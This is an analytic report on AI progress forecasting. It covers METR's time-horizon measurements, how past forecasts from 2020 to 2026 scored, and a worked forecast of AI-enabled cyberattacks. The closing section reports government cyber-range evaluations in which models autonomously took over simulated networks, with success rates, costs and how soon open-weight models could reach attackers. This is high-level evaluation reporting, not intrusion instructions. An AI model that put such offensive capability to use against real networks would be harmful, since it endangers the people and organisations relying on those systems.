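The human times are another possible source of error. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, a reanalysis posted on a forum in late November, accounted for the small number of human attempts at each task, the failed attempts and the guessed times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but counting people's failures raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A consistent error in the human times as large as the differences between individual people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

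The two results are consistent. If every human time is too short by the same factor, every horizon is too short by that factor, and the line on the logarithmic chart moves up without changing its slope. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, or about five months at one doubling every 4.3 months. An analyst can add five months to each end of the forecast.

An error that grows with task length would change the slope of the trend. ErnestScribbler suspects that stronger engineers attempted the harder tasks, but lacked the data to check. If so, the long tasks would take an ordinary professional longer than METR recorded. The latest models' estimated horizons would be too low, and the true doubling time would be shorter than the published one.

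Horizons also don't show how a model fails during a long task. If it had the same small chance of a fatal mistake in every minute, its chance of success would halve each time the task grew by the length of its 50% horizon, and its 80% horizon would be about a third of its 50% horizon. But a mixture of tasks that it always solves and tasks that it never solves could produce a very similar curve without any steady risk. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) argues that horizon curves can't distinguish such explanations, but that repeated runs of the same task can. GPT-5 always solved a third of the tasks and never solved another third, which suggests that the differences between tasks matter a lot. Whether a failure comes from chance or from the task itself determines whether an attacker should try again.

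### From the test to the job

METR warns that an eight-hour horizon does not mean AI can do a day of somebody's job. Its tasks are self-contained, and the people it times have never seen them before, so they work more like new contractors than like employees who know the code and would finish sooner. Real work also has vaguer goals and involves other people. METR found that models did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result than when a program scored it.

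It expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several powers of ten. In some fields the horizon may hardly be useful. Nguyen and Fithian mention that the time humans take predicted AI success poorly on METR's video-understanding tasks, and that Mertens and colleagues found the same across a broad range of office work. When success barely depends on task length, $\beta$ is small and a slight gain in ability lengthens the horizon greatly, so even a spectacular rise would mean very little. A gain that triples the horizon when $\beta$ is 0.6 multiplies it by 27 when $\beta$ is 0.2.

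In November METR added tasks that need judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of them. In one, METR's staff scored new tests of AI that models had designed. The designs were "clearly below the bar" a year earlier, and those from newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 were only "borderline above the bar". In the other, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people. So models are improving at this kind of work too, but there is no doubling time for it, and METR's Matt Putz expects such trends to remain hard to establish.

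Naam gives the largest estimate of the gap between AI performance on tests and at work. The estimate compares horizons extrapolated from the Epoch index with figures OpenAI and Google published about tasks inside their own companies. For the same models, at 80% success, the extrapolated horizon was 33 times OpenAI's internal one and 41 times Google's. When Naam used the best model available on 1 September, the ratios rose to 133 and 177. Dividing that model's extrapolated horizon of 26.7 hours by those ratios gives internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

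The smaller ratios are fairer because they don't attribute differences between models to the test, but they are still very large. A factor of 33 is five doublings, so if real work followed the same trend from a lower start, it would lag the test by 18 months at the November rate and almost three years at the original one. Naam thinks even this is too optimistic, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations did.

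That OpenAI's models do worse on real work is not in dispute. Newsroom America reports that OpenAI itself found them weaker on tasks set by its employees than on the more easily checked tasks in METR's original set. The disagreement is over what the gap means, and Naam's article lists three objections from readers:

- The Epoch index may be the wrong basis for the comparison. The extrapolated horizons are conversions from index scores, so an error in the conversion goes straight into the ratio.
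- Anthropic may be far ahead of the other two companies. Naam used little or no Anthropic data because the company hasn't published comparable figures.
- Some of the tasks that employees set may be impossible.

The last objection could matter more than it seems to. If 15% of real tasks, at every length, can't be done because the request is confused or a file is missing, a model has to succeed on 94% of the possible tasks to succeed on 80% of all tasks. With $\beta$ at 0.6, that cuts its 80% horizon to a fifth. If 20% of tasks were impossible, no model could have an 80% horizon at all. A fivefold reduction can't explain a factor of 33 alone, but together with the employees' advantage in context it might explain a good part of it. Comparing the 50% horizons would help, since impossible tasks distort those much less.

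The choice of measure can move a forecast by years. At the November rate, a model would complete half of METR-style tasks that take a person a working month in March 2027. If the forecast instead starts from 12-minute tasks at 80% success inside OpenAI in autumn 2026, a working month is 9.7 doublings away. AI would reach it in autumn 2029 at the same rate, or in mid-2032 at the original rate. An analyst asking when AI will replace a laboratory's researchers should start nearer the second starting point. Breaking into a computer network is closer to METR's tasks, because the attacker can tell at once whether it worked and, like a new contractor, usually starts without knowing the system.

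## How forecasts of each kind have scored since 2020

Many forecasts made since 2020 can now be checked against what happened. Most forecasters underestimated how capable AI would become. They were more accurate about the wider economy, where they expected little change and little has occurred so far. A few well-known forecasts, mostly from company leaders, predicted change sooner than it came.

### How to score a forecast

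For a yes-or-no question, the usual measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome. In July 2025, AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. Three years earlier, a group of superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance, and a group of AI experts 8.6%. Their scores are

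$$(0.023-1)^2 \approx 0.95 \quad \text{and} \quad (0.086-1)^2 \approx 0.84$$

Both groups did much worse than the 0.25 that someone would score by answering 50% to every question. One such miss is weak evidence of poor forecasting, because events with a true 2.3% chance should happen about once in 43 times. Many such misses by the same forecaster are stronger evidence.

The Brier score also makes these two forecasts look about equally bad, although the experts thought the event nearly four times as likely as the superforecasters did. A planner may care more about that ratio. If a precaution is worth taking whenever the risk is above 5%, only the experts' forecast would have justified it.

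Forecasters usually predict a quantity such as a test score by giving a range with a stated probability. About eight in ten outcomes should fall inside 80% ranges. In a review of forecasts published in October 2026, Todd reports that three outcomes fell inside his ranges and two fell outside, both because progress was faster than he predicted. If those were 80% ranges and the questions were unrelated, a calibrated forecaster would miss at least two of five about a quarter of the time. Five questions are too few to judge anyone's calibration, but the direction of the misses is informative when many other forecasters missed in the same direction.

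### The 2022 tournament

The Olympiad forecasts come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held in 2022 before ChatGPT came out. Its 169 participants, a mix of superforecasters and specialists, answered 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the 38 questions that now have answers. The table shows the probability each group gave to the AI results that occurred.

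| Result | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Better language models raised all four results, so the superforecasters made something closer to one large mistake than four separate ones. If the results had been unrelated, the superforecasters' figures would imply a 1 in 32,000 chance of seeing all four, and the experts' figures about 1 in 500.

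The experts forecast AI more accurately than the superforecasters because they expected more progress. It's hard to tell whether they also understood AI better, because specialists may simply expect a lot from their own technology. Climate experts were also more optimistic than superforecasters, and that made them less accurate. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while superforecasters had expected $4.50 and the experts $3.50.

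Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat a rule that extended the current trend, or even a rule that predicted no change. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts greatly improved accuracy, but the median still didn't clearly beat the trend rule.

This is the closest thing to a direct comparison between trend extrapolation and human judgement, and extrapolation did well. However, the questions suited both extrapolation and forecasts of no change, because many were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. A forecast of no change would have been very inaccurate for the AI benchmarks.

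### Forecasts made since 2025

The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, LEAP, began in 2025 and offers a more recent test. It has over 330 experts and 60 superforecasters, some of them from the IARPA tournament of 2011 to 2015, according to the institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*.

One of its questions was about FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check. Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025, forecast a best score of 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, which was higher than most of the panel's forecasts. The best score was already about 40% by the end of 2025, and it reached 94% in September 2026.

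A different group had done much better on the same benchmark. In a survey that the website AI Digest opened around the start of 2025, 421 people forecast AI progress for that year. They were mostly junior AI professionals, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the results.

| Question for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
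|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems; a human expert's reference solution scores 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing faults in real software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's most important problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

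The respondents' forecasts were also 20 percentage points too low on a cybersecurity benchmark. Their forecasts were roughly right on the technical questions. Even these respondents, who had volunteered for a survey about rapid AI progress and might be expected to exaggerate it, were far too low on revenue. Those who expected human-level AI by 2030 scored about the same as those who expected it later.

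FrontierMath also shows how much a trend forecast depends on its starting point. The best score was 2% when the survey opened, and OpenAI's o3 model then raised it to 24%. If the odds of solving a problem grow by a constant factor each year, the rise from 2% to 40.7% multiplies them by about 34, and another year at that pace gives 96% at the end of 2026. The rise from 24% to 40.7% only roughly doubles the odds, which gives 60%. An analyst could have defended either forecast in January 2026, but the 94% score in September was close to the first.

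Todd says he did not fully appreciate at the time that going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%. Forecasters who think in percentage points will tend to guess too low when scores are small and too high when scores approach 100%. The second error may explain the overestimates on SWE-bench, where some of the 421 forecasters expected scores to rise as quickly near 100% as in the middle of the range.

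Forecasts were also far off on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming. Todd's forecast of 23% by the end of 2026 was again well above average, but the best model reached 53% a year early. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* shows that the panel disagreed widely. The most optimistic quarter of its superforecasters expected at least 60% on the hard problems by 2030.

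### Choosing the slower trend

The panel's forecasts of METR's time horizon suggest why so many people's forecasts were too low. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the panel forecast the longest task that a model would complete with 80% success by the end of the year. The best figure at the start of the survey was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public.

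Those numbers look like a trend forecast. Someone who started from 1.5 hours and applied METR's original doubling time of seven months would get

$$1.5 \times 2^{8.4/7} \approx 3.4 \text{ hours}$$

Extrapolating with the 4.3-month doubling time that METR had published in January gives 5.8 hours. The panelists' answer of 3.4 hours fits the older, slower trend. They may have reached it by another route, but they don't seem to have ignored the trend.

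On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which already exceeded the public's forecast for the whole year. Even at the slowest published rate, the horizon would have passed 3.5 hours about five weeks later. Todd says a model reached three hours in April, using the date Mythos appeared rather than the date METR published the measurement. Todd's forecast was 6 hours, close to the faster trend.

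Ajeya Cotra, whose 2020 report on biological anchors had also underestimated the pace of progress, made a similar choice in January 2026. The best model then had a time horizon of about five hours at 50% success, and extending the trend since 2019 gave a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra saw signs that the trend had recently sped up, so she raised her median forecast to 24 hours, with 20th and 80th percentiles of 15 and 40 hours.

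Three weeks later, Claude Opus 4.6 came out with a horizon of about 12 hours. By March, Cotra had concluded in *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) that the forecast was much too conservative. She guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year, if it could still be measured.

METR's older tests can't measure horizons that long, so nobody can score either forecast precisely. But the three trend lines from Opus 4.6 reach 31, 55 and 75 hours in late November. All three exceed Cotra's original median, and the higher two exceed the 80th percentile. For the revised guess to be right, growth would have to be slightly faster than METR's fastest published rate.

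Cotra also gave a 10% chance that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2026. That hasn't happened with under a month left, and the forecast will score 0.01 if it doesn't. Cotra's forecast of a measured trend that same month was too cautious, but caution was sensible for full automation, which depended on much more than the trend.

Todd blames the same choice for many of his own errors. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 it wasn't clear whether the faster pace would last or return to the earlier average. His forecasts often fell halfway between the two, but the faster pace lasted. Expecting a return to the average is a form of base-rate reasoning, and it is usually sound because an unusually good year often involves some luck.

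### Mathematics arrived decades early

The largest miss concerns famous unsolved problems. In late 2024, AI Impacts surveyed researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Todd reports that their median forecast for AI solving a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for each of the seven Millennium problems. Todd gives the survey's sample as over 1,000. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* gives the full number of respondents in its title, though some may not have answered this question.

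OpenAI published an AI solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026) reports that on 20 November Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of another, the Riemann hypothesis, found with the company's model Claude. The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. After several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). The researchers' median forecast was 28 years too late.

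A median of 2054 still leaves some chance of 2026. If the 50% chance before 2054 were spread evenly over the thirty years, about 3% would fall in the first two. But others who gave explicit probabilities for early dates weren't much more optimistic. Todd had given a 7% chance by December 2027. Alexander (2026) says in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that leading human and AI forecasters gave 2026 only a 5% chance as late as this summer, a few months before it happened.

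In August and September 2025, the LEAP panel asked an easier question, which counted AI either solving a Millennium problem or substantially assisting in solving one (LEAP, *Wave 2*, 2025). *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that experts gave this a 60% chance by 2040. That forecast scores a respectable 0.16, but a planner who read it as "probably in the 2030s" would have been unprepared.

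Sarma and colleagues warn that surveys of AI researchers may include too many optimists about their field. Any such bias was too small to matter here. Knowing how AI works evidently didn't help researchers much in predicting what it would do in fields other than their own.

This miss is also some evidence against the view that benchmarks measure the wrong thing. Todd had expected a wide gap between problems with known answers, like those in FrontierMath, and problems that need a new idea. The gap in mathematics turned out to be small, as the FrontierMath score reached 94% in the same month as the Navier–Stokes solution. Mathematics is unusually favourable to AI because a computer can check a proof. The result should make an analyst less confident of a gap in other checkable work, but it is much weaker evidence about diplomacy or military planning.

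### AI 2027 and its authors' changing dates

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario in which AI automates coding early in 2027 and superintelligence follows by the end of the year. Unlike most scenarios, it included many numbers that people could check.

In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded their own scenario in February by comparing the pace of events with the pace it predicted. For example, OpenAI was worth $300 billion when they published the scenario, which had companies worth $500 billion two months later, in June. OpenAI took about six months, until October, to reach that value, so events on this item moved at roughly a third of the predicted pace.

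Other predictions were more accurate. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion in the scenario. Time horizons on coding tasks grew at 1.04 times the pace of the authors' central forecast, but only 0.66 times the pace of a curve they had published by mistake. Overall, the measured quantities moved at about 65% of the predicted pace. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories gives 75%, though the authors think that is a worse measure.

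A forecast that is too fast by a constant factor is easy to correct. The scenario's 2027 events happen 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, they would happen 32 to 51 months after publication, or late 2027 to mid-2029. In July 2026, the authors' preliminary estimate of the pace rose to about 75%, which moves the range to August 2027 through December 2028. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then put the pace at 70% to 90%.

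The scenario described the course of events its authors thought most likely, not their median forecast. Their expected dates have moved later and then earlier again.

| When they gave the forecast | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025, the scenario | Automated coding, then superintelligence | During 2027 |
| February 2026 | Automated coding | 2029 (Kokotajlo); early 2030s (Lifland) |
| First-quarter update, 2026 | Automated coding | Mid-2028 (Kokotajlo) |
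| August 2026 | AI that makes human researchers unnecessary | Even odds before 2029 (Kokotajlo) |
| November 2026 | AI that makes human researchers unnecessary | 2027 (all the authors) |

The third row comes from the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), and the last two from Lifland and colleagues. The second milestone is harder, so the shift since spring is larger than it looks.

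METR's study of Anthropic prompted the last change. Lifland and colleagues read it as showing that AI had sped up the company's progress by a factor of 1.7, five months ahead of the scenario. In February, research speed-up had been among the items running behind. Less than three months before the November update, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of a speed-up that large below 4%.

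That is a large error for the model if METR's estimate is right. But METR's range for the total speed-up starts at 1.3, and the model would look much better at that level. Forecasters should also change their forecasts when evidence arrives, but a planner shouldn't treat any one of these dates as firm when a single report can move it by more than a year.

### Forecasts that ran too fast

Some public forecasts were much too fast. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website that grades well-known predictions, counted one success and four failures among the five it had settled by September 2026. The success was the Olympiad gold medal. The failures were:

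- Geoffrey Hinton's forecast that AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021
- Dario Amodei's that AI would write 90% of code by 2025
- Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025
- Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025

The site picks the most publicized AI forecasts, so one in five isn't a base rate for AI forecasts in general. But these are the forecasts ministers are most likely to have heard.

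Todd judges company leaders less harshly, finding them only a little too optimistic. He suggests that when they said something would happen in six months, it usually took six to eighteen. Both verdicts can be right because the website's scoring treats a forecast that comes true a year late as a failure, while Todd counts it as nearly correct. Whether a year matters depends on the decision, and it would matter a lot to a hospital that had stopped training radiologists.

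Todd's correction works for short forecasts. It would turn a two-year forecast into a range of two to six years, but nobody has tested it on forecasts that long.

Anthropic has also predicted powerful AI by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027* gave this about a 6% chance, using its own definition of powerful AI because Anthropic's was imprecise. The forecast will soon be due, and Anthropic and Redwood may disagree about whether it came true.

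Trend forecasters also overshot on SWE-bench. *AI 2027* predicted that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%, less than a fifth of the expected rise. The AI Digest forecasters' predictions for the end of the year were also too high. Because both groups overshot, the cause was probably something about the benchmark, such as the difficulty of its last problems. Epoch AI considered whether faulty questions explained the gap but found too few of them.

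### Growth, jobs and revenue

Forecasts of slow change have been most accurate for the economy as a whole. Todd, who thought there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, wrote in 2025 that most of the economy would carry on as normal for a while. Most other forecasters agreed. By October 2026, Todd saw no large effect of AI on GDP or employment.

This was an easy forecast, and people on both sides made it, so it can't show whose method is better. Economic growth and employment change slowly in most years, so predicting no change usually works. Predicting when it will stop working is harder. The forecasts of 2.5% annual growth by 2030 aren't due yet, and neither are most of the panel's forecasts of junior hiring at large technology companies, which the median expert expected to stay near its current low.

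AI adoption has been faster than expected. Todd reports that most panelists expected AI to assist with 4% of work by the end of 2025, and that the actual figure was 5.7%. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* reports that the experts' median forecast for 2030 was 18% of US work hours. If the 5.7% and 18% figures measure the same thing, adoption now has to grow by only 26% a year to reach the 2030 forecast.

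AI revenue has beaten almost every forecast. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and they had reached $100 billion by July. Even *AI 2027* projected annualised revenue of only $38 billion for its largest company in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion. Todd's forecast of $225 billion for all leading developers by the end of the year may be too high.

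AI revenue can grow rapidly while the economy looks ordinary, because $100 billion in revenue is only about 0.3% of US GDP, and some of it comes from abroad. Revenue could triple again and still be only about 1%. A security analyst who waits for AI to show up in national statistics will therefore learn very late how many people are using it.

### Military technology after twenty years or more

Most of the AI forecasts scored so far looked ahead three years or less. Procurement planners need to look much further ahead, and the best evidence on longer forecasts comes from *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (2018), by Kott and Perconti of the US Army Research Laboratory.

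Researchers searched for publications from 1990 to 2000 that described military technology in 2020, and kept five sets of work, including a think-tank report, a magazine article and a novel by an intelligence officer. They took 81 statements from these, such as "A tank munition will be laser-guided". Ten senior Army scientists then rated how true each statement was, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (entirely). A technology counted as real if anyone in the world had tested a complete system, put one on sale or used one even experimentally.

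The average score was 0.76. Forecasts about information did much better than forecasts about physical effects.

| Type of technology | Average score |
|---|---|
| Sensing and collecting information | 0.95 |
| Cyber and electronic warfare | 0.94 |
| Command and control | 0.81 |
| Weapons fired at targets out of sight | 0.75 |
| Protection | 0.67 |
| Vehicles and other platforms | 0.66 |
| Weapons fired at visible targets | 0.50 |

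The first three types together averaged 0.87, and the other four 0.65. An earlier study by Richard Albright found the same pattern in forecasts made in 1967 for the year 2000. About 80% of those on computers and communications were right, compared with fewer than half of the rest. Albright suggested that the computing and communications forecasts did better because steady trends in cost and performance were already visible in 1967. If he is right, the result supports trend extrapolation for computing, though Kott and Perconti say the reasons for the difference are far from obvious.

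Part of the difference comes from disagreement among the forecasters. In the lowest-scoring group, one author predicted no laser weapons on aircraft or ground vehicles, while two others predicted an airborne laser that could shoot down aircraft. Predictions about electromagnetic guns conflicted in the same way. These conflicting predictions make up four of the nine in the group, and they could hardly all come true.

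The 0.76 score overstates how useful the forecasts are to a planner who needs dates, because Kott and Perconti accepted any technology that existed by 2020, however early it appeared. Fye and colleagues required the technology to arrive within 30% of the forecast's length from the predicted year, which for a 25-year forecast is seven and a half years either way. They found that only 14% of technology forecasts for more than ten years ahead were successful. Forecasters seem to be much better at predicting which technologies will exist than when they will appear.

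Kott and Perconti also removed the caveats from the original forecasts, so "possible if research succeeds" became "will be available", which could make a careful forecaster look overconfident. More importantly, they didn't count technologies that the forecasters failed to mention, so a list could score 0.76 and still miss the weapon that mattered most. They consider such omissions, which would include a technology that an adversary introduced by surprise, as serious as false predictions.

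### Few questions and shared causes

Ranking the two methods from these results is difficult because the questions overlap. Suppose a forecaster's errors on $n$ questions all have the same correlation $\rho$ with one another. Their average then carries about as much information as

$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

separate questions. Twenty AI benchmarks with a correlation of 0.5 are worth fewer than two. If progress had slowed in 2025, most of the same forecasters would have looked too optimistic on most of the same questions.

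The forecasts also don't divide cleanly into the two kinds. Superforecasters are known for using base rates, but their horizon forecast matches an extrapolation. Cotra and Todd both started from trends and then moderated them. Only the tournament's automatic rules used one method throughout. The record supports a narrower conclusion, that since 2024 people who moderated a measured AI trend because it looked too steep have usually been wrong, with SWE-bench the main exception.

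Alexander calls AI an anomaly, a field where techniques that work well elsewhere keep producing forecasts of progress that are too slow. Forecasting research doesn't yet explain why. AI forecasting systems now match or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, but they have underestimated AI progress too. An analyst shouldn't assume that these systems' general record applies to their AI timelines.

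Accuracy in forecasting benchmarks also doesn't show who is right about AGI or catastrophe. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found no significant correlation between people's short-run accuracy and their estimates of long-run risks. The tournament's next large set of questions comes due in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he does, the experts will score 0.83 and the superforecasters 0.98. If he doesn't, the scores will be 0.008 and 0.0001, making it almost impossible to distinguish the two groups.

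## How to combine the methods in a forecast of AI-enabled cyberattacks

A forecaster can use each method for the part of a question it suits, even without knowing which is better overall. Cyberattacks are a good example, because evaluators carefully measure the hacking ability of AI models, while data on the resulting harm are poor. The question here is how much AI will increase the damage from cyberattacks in the two years to December 2028.

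The forecast should be a number that someone could at least estimate afterwards. Let $M$ be the damage that cyberattacks do in those two years, divided by the damage they would have done if AI had stayed as it was at the end of 2025. If $M$ is 2, advances in AI have doubled the damage, and if it is below 1, they have helped defenders more than attackers. Trends in test results help forecast what models will be able to do and when attackers will have them, and the record of past attacks helps estimate how much harm will follow.

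### What the models can do

The most useful measurements come from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models. It builds cyber ranges, simulated computer networks that a model has to take over without human help.

In April 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a range called The Last Ones. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* covers a newer version's results in May. The latest results are in AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

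| Reported | Range | Model | Complete takeovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | The Last Ones (small company, weak defences) | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Cooling Tower (industrial control system) | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy (stronger defences) | GPT-5.6 Sol | none |
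| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

AISI spent five months building the Zero Energy range and expected it to stay difficult for some time. Unlike the earlier ranges, it had no planted way in. In *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, Constantin (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The five hours in the headline was the time of the fastest run.

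The test conditions limit what these results show about real attacks. AISI tested the models without the safeguards that OpenAI applies in public use. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that Zero Energy had automated security controls but no security team watching and responding, and that the network was smaller than most company networks, with no cloud systems or real users. It also notes that a setup error gave the models more internal access at the start than AISI intended, similar to an attacker who already had a foothold. On the other hand, the models had no internet access, and AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling".

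Twelve successes in twelve runs are good evidence about this one network. If the true success rate were below 78%, a perfect score would happen less than 5% of the time. But the runs are much weaker evidence about other networks, because whatever weakness let the model in once was there for all twelve runs, so for a forecast about companies in general, they are closer to one observation than to twelve.

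The ranges also can't support a trend line by themselves. Each one is harder than the last by an amount that AISI can't measure, and a model that completes a range every time could be just capable enough to do so or far more capable. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) addresses this by combining about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. That trend would have produced a model this capable in about November 2026 instead of April.

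That result mostly concerns writing exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a known flaw. The evidence on finding new flaws is weaker. In May, 21 organisations recorded 262% more serious vulnerabilities than the 2025 baseline, but Anthropic had provided up to $100 million in free use of its models for the search. Older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. In curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concludes that both Mythos Preview and earlier models were very good at finding flaws. Mythos Preview had a clearer advantage in raising fewer false alarms, which saves people time.

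Progress continued after that review. In June, Anthropic's Mythos 5 completed 36.7% of the runs on CyScenarioBench, a test of whole attacks built by the company Irregular. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra completed 59%. Irregular also tested that model on real software and hardware, where it solved 39% of the hard challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any in the hardest group, so these challenges can still be used to measure whether the trend continues or breaks with later models.

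Thesis9 reports that AISI has repeatedly raised its forecasts this year and sees no sign of a slowdown. It is safest to assume that AI can already take over a small network that nobody is actively defending, and to forecast the next step, which is taking one over while defenders respond.

### When attackers will have the models

OpenAI added tighter safeguards before it released GPT-6.2 Astra, so most attackers can't freely use the version that AISI tested. But they can wait for an equally capable open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. In 2025, open-weight models were six to ten months behind the best closed models in AISI's cyber tests. By August 2026, according to The Decoder, the gap was about four months on some measures and seven months on The Last Ones.

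If those gaps last, a model about as good as GPT-6.2 Astra will become available for attackers to download between March and June 2027. AISI warns that its comparison doesn't predict whether open models will match the recent jumps in ability. Even if the gap grew to a year, attackers would have such a model for about half of the forecast period, as long as developers kept releasing their best open models.

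Using a model well takes more than access to it. In May, Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) described early users who still had to direct the models and check their work. Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) made a similar argument, but quoted a user who found that Mythos needed less detailed instructions than earlier models. The Zero Energy results suggest that the need for skilled users is shrinking quickly, at least on networks of that kind.

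Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Many attackers combine security-testing software with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones.

### The record of cyber warnings

The forecaster uses base rates to consider how much harm new attack capabilities have done in the past. In 1991 the security consultant Winn Schwartau warned the US Congress of an "electronic Pearl Harbor". In October 2012 Leon Panetta, then US defence secretary, warned of a "cyber-Pearl Harbor" that would cause physical destruction and loss of life.

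No cyberattack has come close to a "cyber Pearl Harbor." By Laplace's rule, 35 years without one since 1991 imply about a 5% chance in the next two years, and 14 years without one since 2012 imply about 12%. Both figures estimate only the chance of a single catastrophe. Less catastrophic but expensive attacks became common in the same period, and a planner who dismissed every warning because the catastrophe never came would have missed most of the damage. Hackers cut off power to about 225,000 Ukrainian customers for several hours in 2015. The NotPetya attack of 2017 cost about $10 billion by a White House estimate, and a 2024 attack on the American payments company Change Healthcare cost its owner about $3 billion.

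The usefulness of the base rate also depends on why the catastrophe didn't happen. The states that could attack an enemy's power grid mostly had little reason to do so outside a war. Criminals usually want a victim who can still pay. Terrorists might have wanted the destruction but lacked the skill. AI does little to change what states and criminals want, so the base rate remains a fair guide to their behavior. But AI could give small violent groups the skill they lacked, so the base rate is least reliable for them.

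### More flaws, and the same share exploited

The security firm VulnCheck counted more than 100,000 new vulnerabilities in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025, and attributes most of the increase to AI, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026). The share that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%.

A steady 1.4% sounds reassuring, but the total has doubled:

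$$0.014 \times 100{,}000 = 1{,}400$$

The 2025 total was below 50,000, so the same share gave fewer than 700 exploited flaws. Defenders now face about twice as many. If AI had mainly found obscure flaws that no attacker would use, the share should have fallen. The share could still rise, because attackers have had little time to use the flaws recorded this autumn.

Damage doesn't necessarily double when the number of exploited flaws doubles. Attackers have limited time and may switch from old flaws to new ones. The damage per flaw also varies enormously. For example, NotPetya and WannaCry, the two most destructive attacks of 2017, spread through the same flaw in Windows.

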